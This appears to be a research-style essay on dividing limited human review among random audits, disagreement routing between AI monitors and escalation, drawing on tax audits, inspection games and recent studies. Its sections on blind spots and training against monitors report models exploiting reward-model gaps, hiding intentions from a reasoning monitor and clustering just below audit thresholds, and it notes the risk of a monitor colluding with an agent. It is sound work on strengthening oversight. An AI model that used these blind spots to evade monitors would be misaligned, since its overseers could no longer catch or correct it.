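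Once Anthropic had discovered the gap, it used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

| Source of the transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although they found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses. For the 62 transcripts, the only remaining doubt is whether the readers missed anything. The 30 random reads leave more uncertainty, because finding no misuse in 30 puts the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate at about 9.5%, or 36 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Adjusting for the small pool lowers this to 34.

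Checking only a few red-teaming transcripts could miss someone planning a real attack, because all of them are supposed to look dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and a red-teaming role would have given them a ready excuse for asking about weapons. At ten minutes each, the other 348 transcripts would have taken about 58 hours to read. That seems a small amount of time to spend on removing the doubt when the concern is a biological weapon.

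A larger uncertainty is how much misuse the model missed in the rest of the 133 million exchanges. The Next Web doesn't mention anyone reading a random sample of the transcripts the model hadn't flagged, and without one the miss rate is unknown. But even a random sample could not have given much reassurance. If staff had read 3,000 random exchanges and found nothing, the 95% upper bound on missed misuse would have been 0.1%, or 133,000 exchanges. Lowering it to 1,000 exchanges would take about 400,000 clean reads, or roughly 13,000 hours at two minutes each. Staff might have used the time better by planting realistic examples of misuse among the transcripts and counting how many the model flagged.

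### Common problems and rare ones

Random audits measure common problems well but rarely catch rare ones. They suit tax agencies because errors on tax returns are common. In Henderson and colleagues' test, nearly half of the randomly chosen audits found at least $200 in unpaid tax. If 5% of the invented company's sessions contained a lesser fault, such as an agent overstating how thoroughly it had tested its code, one day's 500 random reads would measure that rate to within about two percentage points.

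The harmful sessions that the company's monitor misses are much rarer, at 28 a day among roughly 99,500 sessions. To measure their rate to within about half of its true value, reviewers would have to find about 16 of them, which would take around 71,000 random reads. That is the company's entire review budget for 142 days.

Random reading is close to useless for finding the rarest incidents. When Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for break-ins by its models, it found four. If each incident took up one transcript, a random sample of 30,000 would have had about a 1-in-4,000 chance of including even one. Automatic filters have blind spots, but they are the only practical way to look for incidents this rare.

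Anthropic already uses random sampling to monitor its staff's use of its models, though mostly to decide what its automatic monitors see. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the company says that one monitor covers a 25% sample of potentially impactful actions by the most common coding agents. Smaller samples cover 0.2% of certain other tool-use traffic and 0.02% of all traffic. Because the sampling rates are known, each flag from the 0.2% sample could count as 500 in an estimate of the total. This would be unreliable for the 0.02% sample, whose coverage Anthropic says is not consistent.

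Each week, the system selects about 50 session records that look the most concerning, and staff read them. If five of the 50 were chosen at random instead, staff would read 260 random records a year. If none of those were harmful, the upper bound on the share of harmful records would be about 1.2%, which is too high to be reassuring about serious sabotage.

Anthropic would learn more from the same five reads a week if it drew them from the flags that its second round of filtering discards, because harm should be much more common there than in the traffic as a whole. According to thezvi, this filtering cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also removed most of the real problems. If 2% of the discarded flags were real, a year's 260 random reads would include about five real ones, enough to show that the filter was losing cases that people should have seen.

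## Does disagreement between checkers pick out the cases that need a person?

Random audits take a lot of reading because most of the cases sampled are harmless. With disagreement routing, a person reviews a case only when two automatic checkers reach different verdicts, just as another radiologist arbitrates in breast screening only when two readers disagree.

In 1992, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed an early version, query by committee, for choosing which examples to label. Developers train several models on the same few labels, then ask people to label the examples on which the models split most evenly. If half the models predict one answer and half the other, half are wrong whichever answer is correct, and a correct label shows which half.

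A common measure of the split is vote entropy, which Dagan and Engelson introduced in 1995. If *v* of the *C* committee members vote for an answer, then

vote entropy = −Σ (*v*/*C*) log₂ (*v*/*C*), summed over the answers.

Disagreement can be scored with the entropy formula from uncertainty sampling, using shares of the vote in place of one model's probabilities. With five monitors, a unanimous vote scores 0, a 4–1 split scores 0.72 and a 3–2 split scores 0.97. Five monitors that each assign a 49% probability of harm would all vote "harmless" and score 0, although all five are uncertain. If three monitors are confident that a session is harmless and two are confident that it is harmful, the score is 0.97, but no single monitor's probabilities would show any uncertainty.

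Vote entropy, which measures disagreement among committee members, can be a good guide to mistakes. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) describes software that labels words by part of speech. On a scale from 0 to 1, vote entropy averaged 0.25 for words the software labeled correctly and 0.66 for words it got wrong. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) points out that duplicate members can distort the score because they all vote the same way.

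### When both monitors miss

Disagreement can reveal a monitor's mistake only if another monitor gets the same case right. Suppose each of two monitors misses a share *m* of harmful cases, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*. The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If each misses 10%, both miss 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. For 1,000 harmful cases, that means:

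| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag the case | 810 | 855 |
| They disagree | 180 | 90 |
| Both miss it | 10 | 55 |

The correlated pair disagrees on half as many harmful cases, so people have less to read even though more harmful cases get through. Reading all 90 disputed cases would not reveal the 55 harmful cases that both checkers missed.

An OpenAI staff member said the company runs several monitors over each session of its internal coding agents, including some that use older models. The staff member also acknowledged the risk of a monitor colluding with an agent that runs on the same model. Older models may reduce that risk, but how much they add depends on how many problems they catch that the newest model misses.

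### How often do different models make the same mistake?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a résumé-screening task. On one set of questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had erred at random. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture or a similar size, shared more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies. Developers who pick the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than they expect.

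Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, Kohli took the majority verdict of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges:

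effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%.

Pairing models from different developers lowered the average correlation only slightly, from about 0.44 for models from the same developer to 0.39. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the answers made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

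Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, which could push models toward the same mistakes. But the panel still provided only 2.7 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of task, so a person is likely to add more independent information than a tenth model.

Panels can still be useful when their errors overlap. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) tested models on a platform's content rules and found that a majority vote of three detected more violations than single models did, with fewer false alarms. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions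 the vote discarded a correct answer that a human reviewer might have recognized.

### How many cases do people see, and what do they gain?

In Kohli's test, the nine models all agreed on 319 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. At least one model dissented on the other 681, and the majority was right on 63.1% of those. If people had reviewed every pair with a dissenter, they would have seen about 90% of the panel's mistakes, but they would have had to read 68% of the pairs. A random 68% would have included about 68% of the mistakes.

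In *IFRS Compliance Verification*, Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 20,000 pairs, each made up of an accounting rule and a passage from a company's accounts. The models disagreed on 44% of the pairs, which analysts then labeled. The models' majority verdict matched the analysts' labels on 64% of these disputed pairs. A classifier trained on the labels reached 82%, partly by learning from the text which model to trust. Nobody checked the 11,161 pairs on which the models agreed, so the models' error rate on those pairs is unknown.

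Routing worked much better for transcribing old French medical directories. In Yi's *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), two models transcribe each entry and a person settles any differences. A second pair of models and another person do the same, and a final reviewer compares the two results. On a test page with 380 fields, the models alone got between 4% and 14% of words wrong, and the full process got 0.3% wrong. The models agreed on more than 85% of 13,595 fields, so people did not have to transcribe those.

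Checking for disagreement suits transcription because a street name can be misread in many ways, so two models that both misread it will usually give different answers. But a monitor that can only output "harmful" or "harmless" can miss a harmful session in only one way, so two monitors that both miss it always agree. Even for transcription, Yi recommends random checks of the fields on which the models agree.

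Whether disagreement beats a single model's confidence depends on the task. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) gave five copies of one model different instructions, such as to focus on harm or on free expression, and had them moderate 1,000 comments. They tested how well several scores picked out the comments that most divided human raters. Vote entropy, which measures how split the copies' votes were, would rank one of these comments above one of the others 66% of the time, compared with 61% for one copy's stated confidence and 50% for guessing. Asking one copy ten times and measuring how often its answers matched did nearly as well as vote entropy, at 64%. Fewer than four of the five copies agreed on 762 comments, so sending all of those to people would cut the number they review by only about a quarter.

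*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) compared the two approaches at equal budgets, but sent the doubtful questions to a stronger model instead of a person. One disagreement score measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On a test of general knowledge, routing by this score closed 80% of the accuracy gap between the two models, averaged over all budgets. Routing by the first model's own uncertainty closed 55%, barely more than the 50% expected from random selection. On some trivia questions, though, the first model's uncertainty worked better. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

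Disagreement also compares well with stated confidence, which can be a very poor measure of doubt. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a model to predict the rolls of weighted dice from written descriptions. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information, and 15 when the description let it predict the rolls almost exactly. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models that scored educational work did better. All three were less confident where human scorers disagreed, though one's confidence fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%.

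### Weak checkers fill the queue

GPT-4.1 caused most of the disagreements in the accounting study. It answered "not complied" on 47% of the pairs that the majority called "not applicable", which accounts for roughly 5,500 of the 8,839 disputed pairs. Without GPT-4.1, analysts would have received about 16% of all pairs instead of 44%. They agreed with it on only 18% of the disputed pairs. Some of its lone dissents were probably right, so dropping it would have lost a few corrections but saved the analysts a lot of time.

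Such waste is worse when harm is rare. The invented company's monitor flags 72 of the day's 100 harmful sessions and about 400 harmless ones. Suppose the company adds a weaker monitor that flags 1% of harmless sessions and only 36 harmful ones, all of which the first monitor also flags. If the false alarms are independent, the day's sessions divide like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
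| Both monitors flag | 36 | 4 |
| Only the first flags | 36 | 396 |
| Only the second flags | 0 | 995 |
| Neither flags | 28 | about 98,500 |

The second monitor adds 995 cases to the queue and no detections. If reviewers read 500 of the 1,467 flagged sessions in no particular order, they would recognize about 20 harmful ones, down from 58. If all 500 came from the sessions on which the monitors disagree, they would recognize about ten. They would also never see the 40 sessions that both monitors flag, 36 of which are harmful. Reviewing only disagreements could make sense only if the company automatically blocked those 40 sessions.

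The weak monitor is more useful for setting the order of review. Reviewers could start with the 40 sessions that both monitors flag and then read those that only the first flags. They would finish all 472 within the budget and recognize 58 harmful sessions, as before, but would read half of the flagged harmful sessions in the first 40 reads.

Before adding a checker, a company can test whether it contributes anything new. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) does this with a small set of labeled cases. Its method adds an LLM judge only if that judge improves the panel's predictions by more than a set threshold, and it uses some judges only for the kinds of case where they help. On a test of whether AI answers were safe, the method used 2.3 judges per case on average and was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 84.1% for all seven judges together. On a set of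 human preferences between answers, it stopped after one judge, which did slightly better than all seven.

### Errors, unclear rules and competing values

Checkers can also disagree when none of them has made a mistake. One comment in Wawer and Chudziak's test accused an unnamed group of losing touch with reality and destroying what others had built. The copies that focused on harm and community norms voted to remove it, while those that focused on free expression and the law voted to keep it. Human raters were also divided, perhaps because they valued free speech differently or because the comment didn't make clear which group it meant.

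The right response depends on the cause:

| Why the checkers disagree | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| One of them made an error | Correct it and keep the verdict as a training label |
| Context is missing | Read the rest of the conversation or ask the user |
| The rule is unclear | Rewrite the rule, which may settle many similar cases |
| People's values differ | Refer the choice to whoever sets the policy, and record the split |

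To deal with unclear rules, *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) averages vote entropy over all the cases that received a given label. Experts can then rewrite the definitions of the labels with the most disagreement first. This takes far less time than settling each case separately.

When values differ, another reviewer's verdict is just another opinion. In the accounting study, three analysts labeled 161 of the disputed pairs, and any two of them agreed 65.8% of the time on average. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.39. Most of the other disputed pairs went to a single analyst, so many of the final labels may depend on which analyst reviewed the pair.

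Reviewers can use their time better by skipping cases where more labels would only confirm that people disagree. Lail tested this on sentence pairs that 100 people had labeled, with a model predicting how opinion would divide on each. Pairs started with anywhere from zero to ten labels. With a budget to review 10% of the pairs, choosing those where the model seemed to lack the most information removed 15.0 units of prediction error. Choosing by total uncertainty, which also favors pairs that divide people, removed 8.2. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels removed 14.3, so the more elaborate method may not be worth the extra effort.

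Wawer and Chudziak tried to identify conflicts over values by comparing the reasons the copies gave. On 127 comments, the copies gave similar reasons but did not reach four-fifths agreement on a verdict. Human raters were more divided over these comments (0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1) than over those where the copies' reasons also differed (0.73). It is therefore reasonable to send comments with this pattern to a person, but the pattern can't show why people disagree, and a model's written reasons may not be what produced its verdict.

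Settling such conflicts by majority vote can discard a minority view. Suppose a phrase is a slur against a group that makes up 20% of raters, and only members of that group recognize it. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would call it abusive about 6% of the time. With nine raters, this falls to about 2%, so a larger panel gives more consistent results but is no fairer to the people the phrase targets. Escalating cases where checkers disagree could send the phrase to someone who knows its history, but only if at least one checker objects to it. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) identifies images on which people disagree but every model gives the same answer. A rule that escalates only when models disagree will never send those images to a person.

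## Which policies leave cases that nobody checks, and can these be exploited?

Every triage policy has a blind spot, a kind of case that it never or almost never sends to a person. Some blind spots let harm through only by accident, but others are predictable enough for a person or a model in training to exploit.

| Policy | Blind spot | Example | Can anyone rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Errors the model is confident about | A fraudulent application that looks like thousands of honest ones | Yes, if they learn what the model is sure of |
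| Risk-weighted flagging | Harm that gets a low score | The fake video of a Scottish councillor, with about 5,000 views | Yes, if they can predict the score |
| Disagreement routing | Harm that every checker misses | A slur that none of the checkers recognizes | Yes, if the checkers keep the same weakness |
| Random audit | Harm too rare to turn up in the sample | Four break-ins among 481 million transcripts | No, they can only bet on the odds |

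In the invented company, 20 of the day's 100 harmful sessions look ordinary. If the monitor gives all 20 a low score with high confidence, and any second monitor does the same, the first three policies will miss them every day. If reviewers spent all 500 daily reads on random sessions, they would see one such session about every ten days. They would catch little harm this way, but nobody could predict which sessions they would read. A person can also deliberately cause harmful sessions to go unchecked by wearing reviewers out with harmless requests, as the simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows.

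### How a model can learn to use a blind spot

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models that couldn't check facts. One reward model, built on Qwen3, tended to score confident details above honest uncertainty. The researchers then asked the trained models 300 questions about things that did not exist, such as made-up studies, laws and companies. Models trained against the Qwen reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers, up from 83% to 95% before that training.

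A reward model built on Llama 3.2 instead gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent. Models trained against it invented details in only 17% to 30% of their answers, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer.

Neither reward model detected when an answer repeated a user's mistake, but neither gave such answers noticeably higher scores. Training changed the rate at which models went along with a user's mistake by no more than nine percentage points. In these experiments, models learned to exploit a blind spot only when training rewarded a behavior within it. Developers can look for the most dangerous gaps by comparing what a monitor misses with what training rewards.

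### Retraining on the cases a monitor selected

A blind spot can also grow without anyone exploiting it. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how with a simple model of a police department with one officer and two areas. In the model, an urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the department draws a ball to decide where the officer goes, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color, which makes a return visit more likely.

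Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should get about 52% of the visits if they are allocated in proportion to crime, but its share approaches 100% in the long run. If the two areas have the same crime rate, the split settles at a random value that depends on the balls the urn started with, and the department never discovers that the rates are the same.

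Crimes that residents report weaken this loop, because reports come in from both areas wherever the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues applied the model to estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California. The area with more drug use should get 56.7% of visits, but it ended up with all of them when the department counted only crimes that police had found. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives it about 60% when residents' reports get equal weight, but this assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate.

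Their remedy is to discount the crimes police find in an area according to how often they visit it. If 90% of visits go to A, the department ignores 90% of the crimes it finds there and 10% of those it finds in B. This method is related to inverse-probability weighting, and it restored the correct split in the simulations. It also worked on PredPol, a policing program that some US cities used, although the predictions remained noisy. The researchers acknowledge that the remedy might fail if the crimes police find, or residents report, don't reflect the true rates.

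Another reason for caution in applying the urn to AI oversight is that the urn records the crimes the officer finds but not the visits that find nothing. A department that divided crimes by visits would see rates of 10% and 11% and have no reason to abandon A. Monitors usually learn from harmless verdicts as well as harmful ones, so a runaway loop is less likely for kinds of session that people read regularly. This doesn't help with kinds that nobody reads, because they produce no verdicts.

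The risk is greater if developers fill this gap by treating every unflagged session as harmless. The invented company would then add 28 harmful sessions a day to its training data with the wrong label. Eight of them look suspicious, so the retrained monitor might give similar sessions lower scores and miss more of them, which would add more wrong labels at the next retraining. This is another reason to train a risk score only on random audits, as the IRS does for one of its main scores.

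### When the score predicts the wrong thing

Even an accurate score will miss cases if it predicts only one kind of harm. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied about 148 million US tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for tax year 2014. It estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The estimate is a range because the IRS does not record race, so the researchers inferred it from names and neighborhoods.

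Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers with low incomes. The IRS selects most of these audits automatically, without using race. Its main program for them looked for credits that people had claimed wrongly, not for unpaid tax of every kind. Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to simulate both targets while auditing the same share of claimants, 1.45%:

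| How the audits are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underreported tax on chosen returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS practice | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not comparable |
| Highest predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Highest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |

Changing the target reversed the gap and raised the underreported tax found per audit by 71%. The claimants who owed most were disproportionately non-Black, and had often hidden so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit. A score based on overclaimed credits counts only part of what they owe, so it ranks them too low.

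Better prediction of the same target would have reduced the gap but not closed it. Even if the IRS had known exactly who had overclaimed credits and by how much, it would have audited 2.31% of Black claimants and 1.23% of the others.

The narrower target has a practical advantage, because the IRS can check many credit claims by mail for less than it costs to audit business income. But choosing the cheaper audits can lose more revenue than it saves in costs. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the IRS had recently audited the lowest earners as often as the highest, partly because of its mail audits, although misreporting rises with income. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that another dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for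 the bottom half.

An AI company could make the same mistake with a monitor that looks for easily confirmed harm, such as a leaked password. Reviewers would find most of its flags correct, but might never learn that subtler sabotage was doing more damage.

### How much inspection does it take to deter someone?

Game theorists study deterrence with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may gain by breaking a rule. Suppose a person gains *g* from misusing an AI system if nobody notices and loses *F* if someone does. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, the misuse is worth (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* on average. It stops being worthwhile when

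*q* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *F*),

where *q* is the probability of inspection times the detection rate. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent threshold for arms-control inspections.

If the invented company read 500 of its 100,000 daily sessions at random, and reviewers recognized 80% of the harmful ones they read, *q* would be 0.4%. To deter misuse, the penalty would have to be at least 249 times the gain. If the only penalty were losing an account that costs $20 to replace, the reviews would deter only misuse worth up to about eight cents.

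The monitor changes these odds unevenly. It flags 90% of the harmful sessions that look suspicious, so reviewers catch 72% of them, and a penalty of 0.4 times the gain is enough to deter the people behind them. It flags none of the harmful sessions that look ordinary, so no penalty would deter someone who could count on looking ordinary. If the company moved 25 of its daily reads to randomly chosen unflagged sessions, that person would have a 0.02% chance of getting caught, and deterring them would take a penalty of about 5,000 times the gain. Such a small random audit deters almost nobody, unless people overestimate their odds of getting caught.

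### Why the best inspection plan is random

Avenhaus uses ticket checks on public transport in Munich to explain why inspectors should be unpredictable. Suppose a ticket costs €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. If inspectors checked everyone, all passengers would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they checked no one, nobody would pay and checking would be worthwhile. Neither side can settle on a fixed plan, because the other would take advantage of it.

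The stable outcome is for both sides to act at random. Inspectors check 5% of passengers (3/60), which makes riding without a ticket cost as much on average as buying one. Meanwhile, 2.5% of passengers don't pay (1.50/60), which makes the fines just cover the cost of the checks. But in 1997, Munich's inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because regular fare dodgers had learned to recognize them.

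The timing of inspections should be random too. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover, facing someone who can see each inspection. Suppose the inspector has one inspection to use in three weeks, and a violator gains 1 if not caught and loses 1 if caught. The best plan is to inspect in the first week with a probability of 1/4. If that week passes without an inspection, the inspector inspects in the second with a probability of 1/3, and otherwise in the third.

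If the inspector commits to these odds, the other side does no better by violating early than by waiting until the inspection is over, so we can expect it to obey the rules before the inspection but not afterward. A review team that reads flags until its daily quota runs out has a similar weakness if outsiders can tell when it has stopped.

Inspectors also have to decide how to divide their attention between targets of unequal value. Security games study this problem for patrols, and audit games extend it to cases where the auditor also sets the punishment. In an invented example, an auditor can check one of two systems. Misusing the first gains 2 and misusing the second gains 6, and getting caught costs 2 in either case. These are the attacker's average gains if the auditor always detects misuse in the system being checked:

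| Auditor's plan | Attack the first system | Attack the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the second | 2 | −2 |
| Check each half the time | 0 | 2 |
| Check the second two-thirds of the time | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last plan is best because it makes both systems equally unattractive to an attacker. Always checking the more valuable system would leave the other unguarded, and reading only the cases with the highest expected harm has the same weakness.

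In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) want an audit plan to work even when everyone knows it, just as a good cipher stays secure after its design becomes public. A plan based on random selection can meet this standard. The IRS, by contrast, keeps the details of its selection methods confidential so that taxpayers can't manipulate their risk of an audit. Blocki and colleagues also account for the harm punishment does to the auditor, since heavy fines can create a fearful workplace.

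The same principle applies when many people are deciding whether to cheat. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers applicants who may lie to get a larger benefit. Its method audits claims more often when the benefit is larger relative to the penalty, so that no false claim is much more tempting than the rest. Under the paper's assumptions, an agency gains nothing by waiting to see what people claim before it sets the audit rates.

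Real reviewers are less interchangeable than those in these models. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for inspectors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. If only one reviewer at a company can read a particular programming language, that person's capacity limits the audit rate for all sessions in that language, however large the rest of the team is.

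### What audits do to people's behavior

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested whether audits deter corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before work began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would definitely check their project. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what each had actually cost.

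On average, about 24% of the reported spending was missing. The share was about eight percentage points lower in villages that expected an audit. Officials knew about the audit before they spent the money, so this difference is evidence of deterrence.

Even so, almost 20% of the money went missing in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but mostly poor paperwork, which would not prove theft in court, so a certain audit did not guarantee punishment. The audits seemed to work best where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to lose. Olken's estimates suggest that missing spending fell to about 6% there.

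Some of the corruption may also have moved to hiring for the project, which the auditors didn't check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials eight points more likely. Olken found some evidence that the jobs were favors, such as relatives being more likely to get the better-paid ones, though officials might have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work.

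How auditors carry out a check can also affect whether people comply afterward. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) found that taxpayers generally reported more honestly after a face-to-face audit, but that audits by mail sometimes made them less compliant. One possible explanation is that a narrow audit shows people how much the tax agency doesn't check. If so, an AI company that warns users about only the most obvious misuse might also show some of them how much it doesn't check.

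### Can a penalty deter an AI model?

A penalty can take away a person's money, job or account, while the closest equivalent for a model is usually a training update that makes the penalized behavior less likely. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, use "incentive" in this sense, so their argument doesn't require a model to think about punishment. They believe developers can align models by designing the right rewards, much as laws influence people by changing which actions benefit them.

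In one theory of auditing, harsher penalties can backfire. One AI model, the solver, answers questions and may produce a persuasive wrong answer, while another, the auditor, decides whether to check. Suppose cheating gives the solver an extra reward of 1, and an audit makes a bad answer worth 10 less than a good one. The two are in balance when the auditor checks 10% of answers. If a harsher penalty doubles the difference to 20, the balance point falls to 5%, but the share of good answers there stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's rewards. The harsher penalty therefore reduces auditing without improving the answers. The same could happen with human reviewers if a company cut their hours whenever they stopped finding much harm.

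In practice, training may never settle at this balance point. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust both models' rewards as training proceeds. In tests with a seven-billion-parameter model, this reduced hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52%.

Wang and colleagues tested audits and fines in training more directly. Most answers received the flawed reward model's score. Audited answers instead received a score from two stronger reward models, minus a fine if the flawed model had overrated them by too much. The researchers varied the audit rate and adjusted the fine so that the product of the two stayed constant. Classical deterrence theory predicts that a rare, heavy fine will then work as well as a frequent, light one.

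Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% improved the trained model's win rate, as judged by other AI models, by about four percentage points, while rare, severe audits were barely better than none. A likely reason is that a model in training learns from the penalties it receives, whereas a person can be deterred by the threat of one. Each training step used 512 answers, so a 2% rate meant about ten audits per step and a 20% rate about 100. If larger models learn in the same way, a developer whose staff can read only 0.5% of sessions can't make up for the low audit rate by making the penalty 249 times the gain.

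A harder problem arises when developers penalize a model for whatever a monitor flags. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses, and the training rewards both equally. Wang and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which training against a monitor that read models' reasoning taught the models to hide their intentions. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards on the assumption that a model may be working against them, therefore don't rely on training to remove bad intentions.

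Wang and colleagues also found a first sign of avoidance in their own experiments. Their targeted audits used a form of disagreement routing, checking an answer when one reward model scored it much higher than another. During training, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, much as taxpayers' reported incomes cluster just below the point where a higher tax rate begins. The effect was small, but random audits were just as effective per audit and had no threshold for the model to stay under.

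Developers can use a check that played no part in training to test whether a model has learned to cause less harm or only to avoid the monitor. If the monitor flags fewer sessions but reviewers who read random sessions find as much harm as before, the model has probably learned to avoid the monitor. If the harm is too rare to measure by reading random sessions, developers would have to set up test situations that tempt the model to misbehave.

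## How should one budget be divided between labeling, monitoring and escalation?

Even with a good triage policy for each purpose, a company still has to decide how many reviewer hours each purpose gets. The standard economic rule for dividing a fixed budget is that the last hour spent on each purpose should be worth the same. If another hour of reading flags would prevent more harm than the last hour of labeling does, the company should move an hour from labeling to flags, and continue until no such move would prevent more harm.

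This invented table gives the harm that each successive hour in a day would prevent, in arbitrary units:

| Use | First hour | Second hour | Third hour | Fourth hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading flags | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Answering escalations | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Labeling | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

With five hours, the company should spend two on flags, two on escalations and one on labeling, which prevents 36 units of harm. The last hour spent on each prevents 6, 5 and 7 units respectively, and no swap would help because the best unused hour would prevent only 4. The first hour of reading flags prevents more harm than the first hour of either other task, but four hours of reading flags would prevent only 20 units.

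The rule is easiest to apply when every use of the budget has the same kind of benefit. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) divides a labeling budget among several estimation tasks. Nobody knows at the start which tasks the AI predicts badly, so each label both improves an estimate and helps decide where the next label should go. The method matched the accuracy of an even split with up to 22.7% fewer labels in one setting and 4.5% fewer in another.

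Labeling, monitoring and escalation bring benefits at different times. Answering an escalation immediately affects one action, while a label may improve the monitor's verdicts on thousands of later cases, or on none. Suppose the invented company spends 50 of its 500 daily reviews on labeling for 30 days. It has only 472 flags a day to read, so 28 of those reviews are spare and the other 22 would otherwise go to reading flags. Reviewers would recognize about 2.7 fewer harmful sessions a day, or 80 over the month. If the labels raise the monitor's detection rate from 72% to 76%, reviewers will then recognize 3.2 more each day, and the company will make up the loss in 25 days. But if it replaces the agent after ten of those days and the monitor has to learn a new set of faults, the company will not have made up the loss.

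Before it collects the labels, the company has to guess how large the improvement will be and how long it will last. Random audits are even harder to value because they mostly produce information, which is worth something only if it could change a decision.

### Deciding what to admit, read and label together

Lykouris and Weng's model addresses part of this problem by making three decisions together: which posts join the review queue, which one a reviewer reads next, and which to label to inform decisions about later posts. The software also makes a decision on every post as it arrives, and that decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it.

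When the software knows how often each type of post is harmful, it admits a new post if

*β* × *r* × *ℓ* ≥ *Q*.

Here *r* is the average loss per time step if the software decides alone, *ℓ* is the number of steps the post stays visible, and *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The product *rℓ* is the loss that a prompt review would avoid. *Q* represents the congestion that another post would add, since a long line means reviewers are already behind on that type. *β* sets how much the avoided loss counts relative to congestion, so a higher value means more reviews but longer waits. The reviewer then reads from the longest line, adjusted for how quickly people can review each type.

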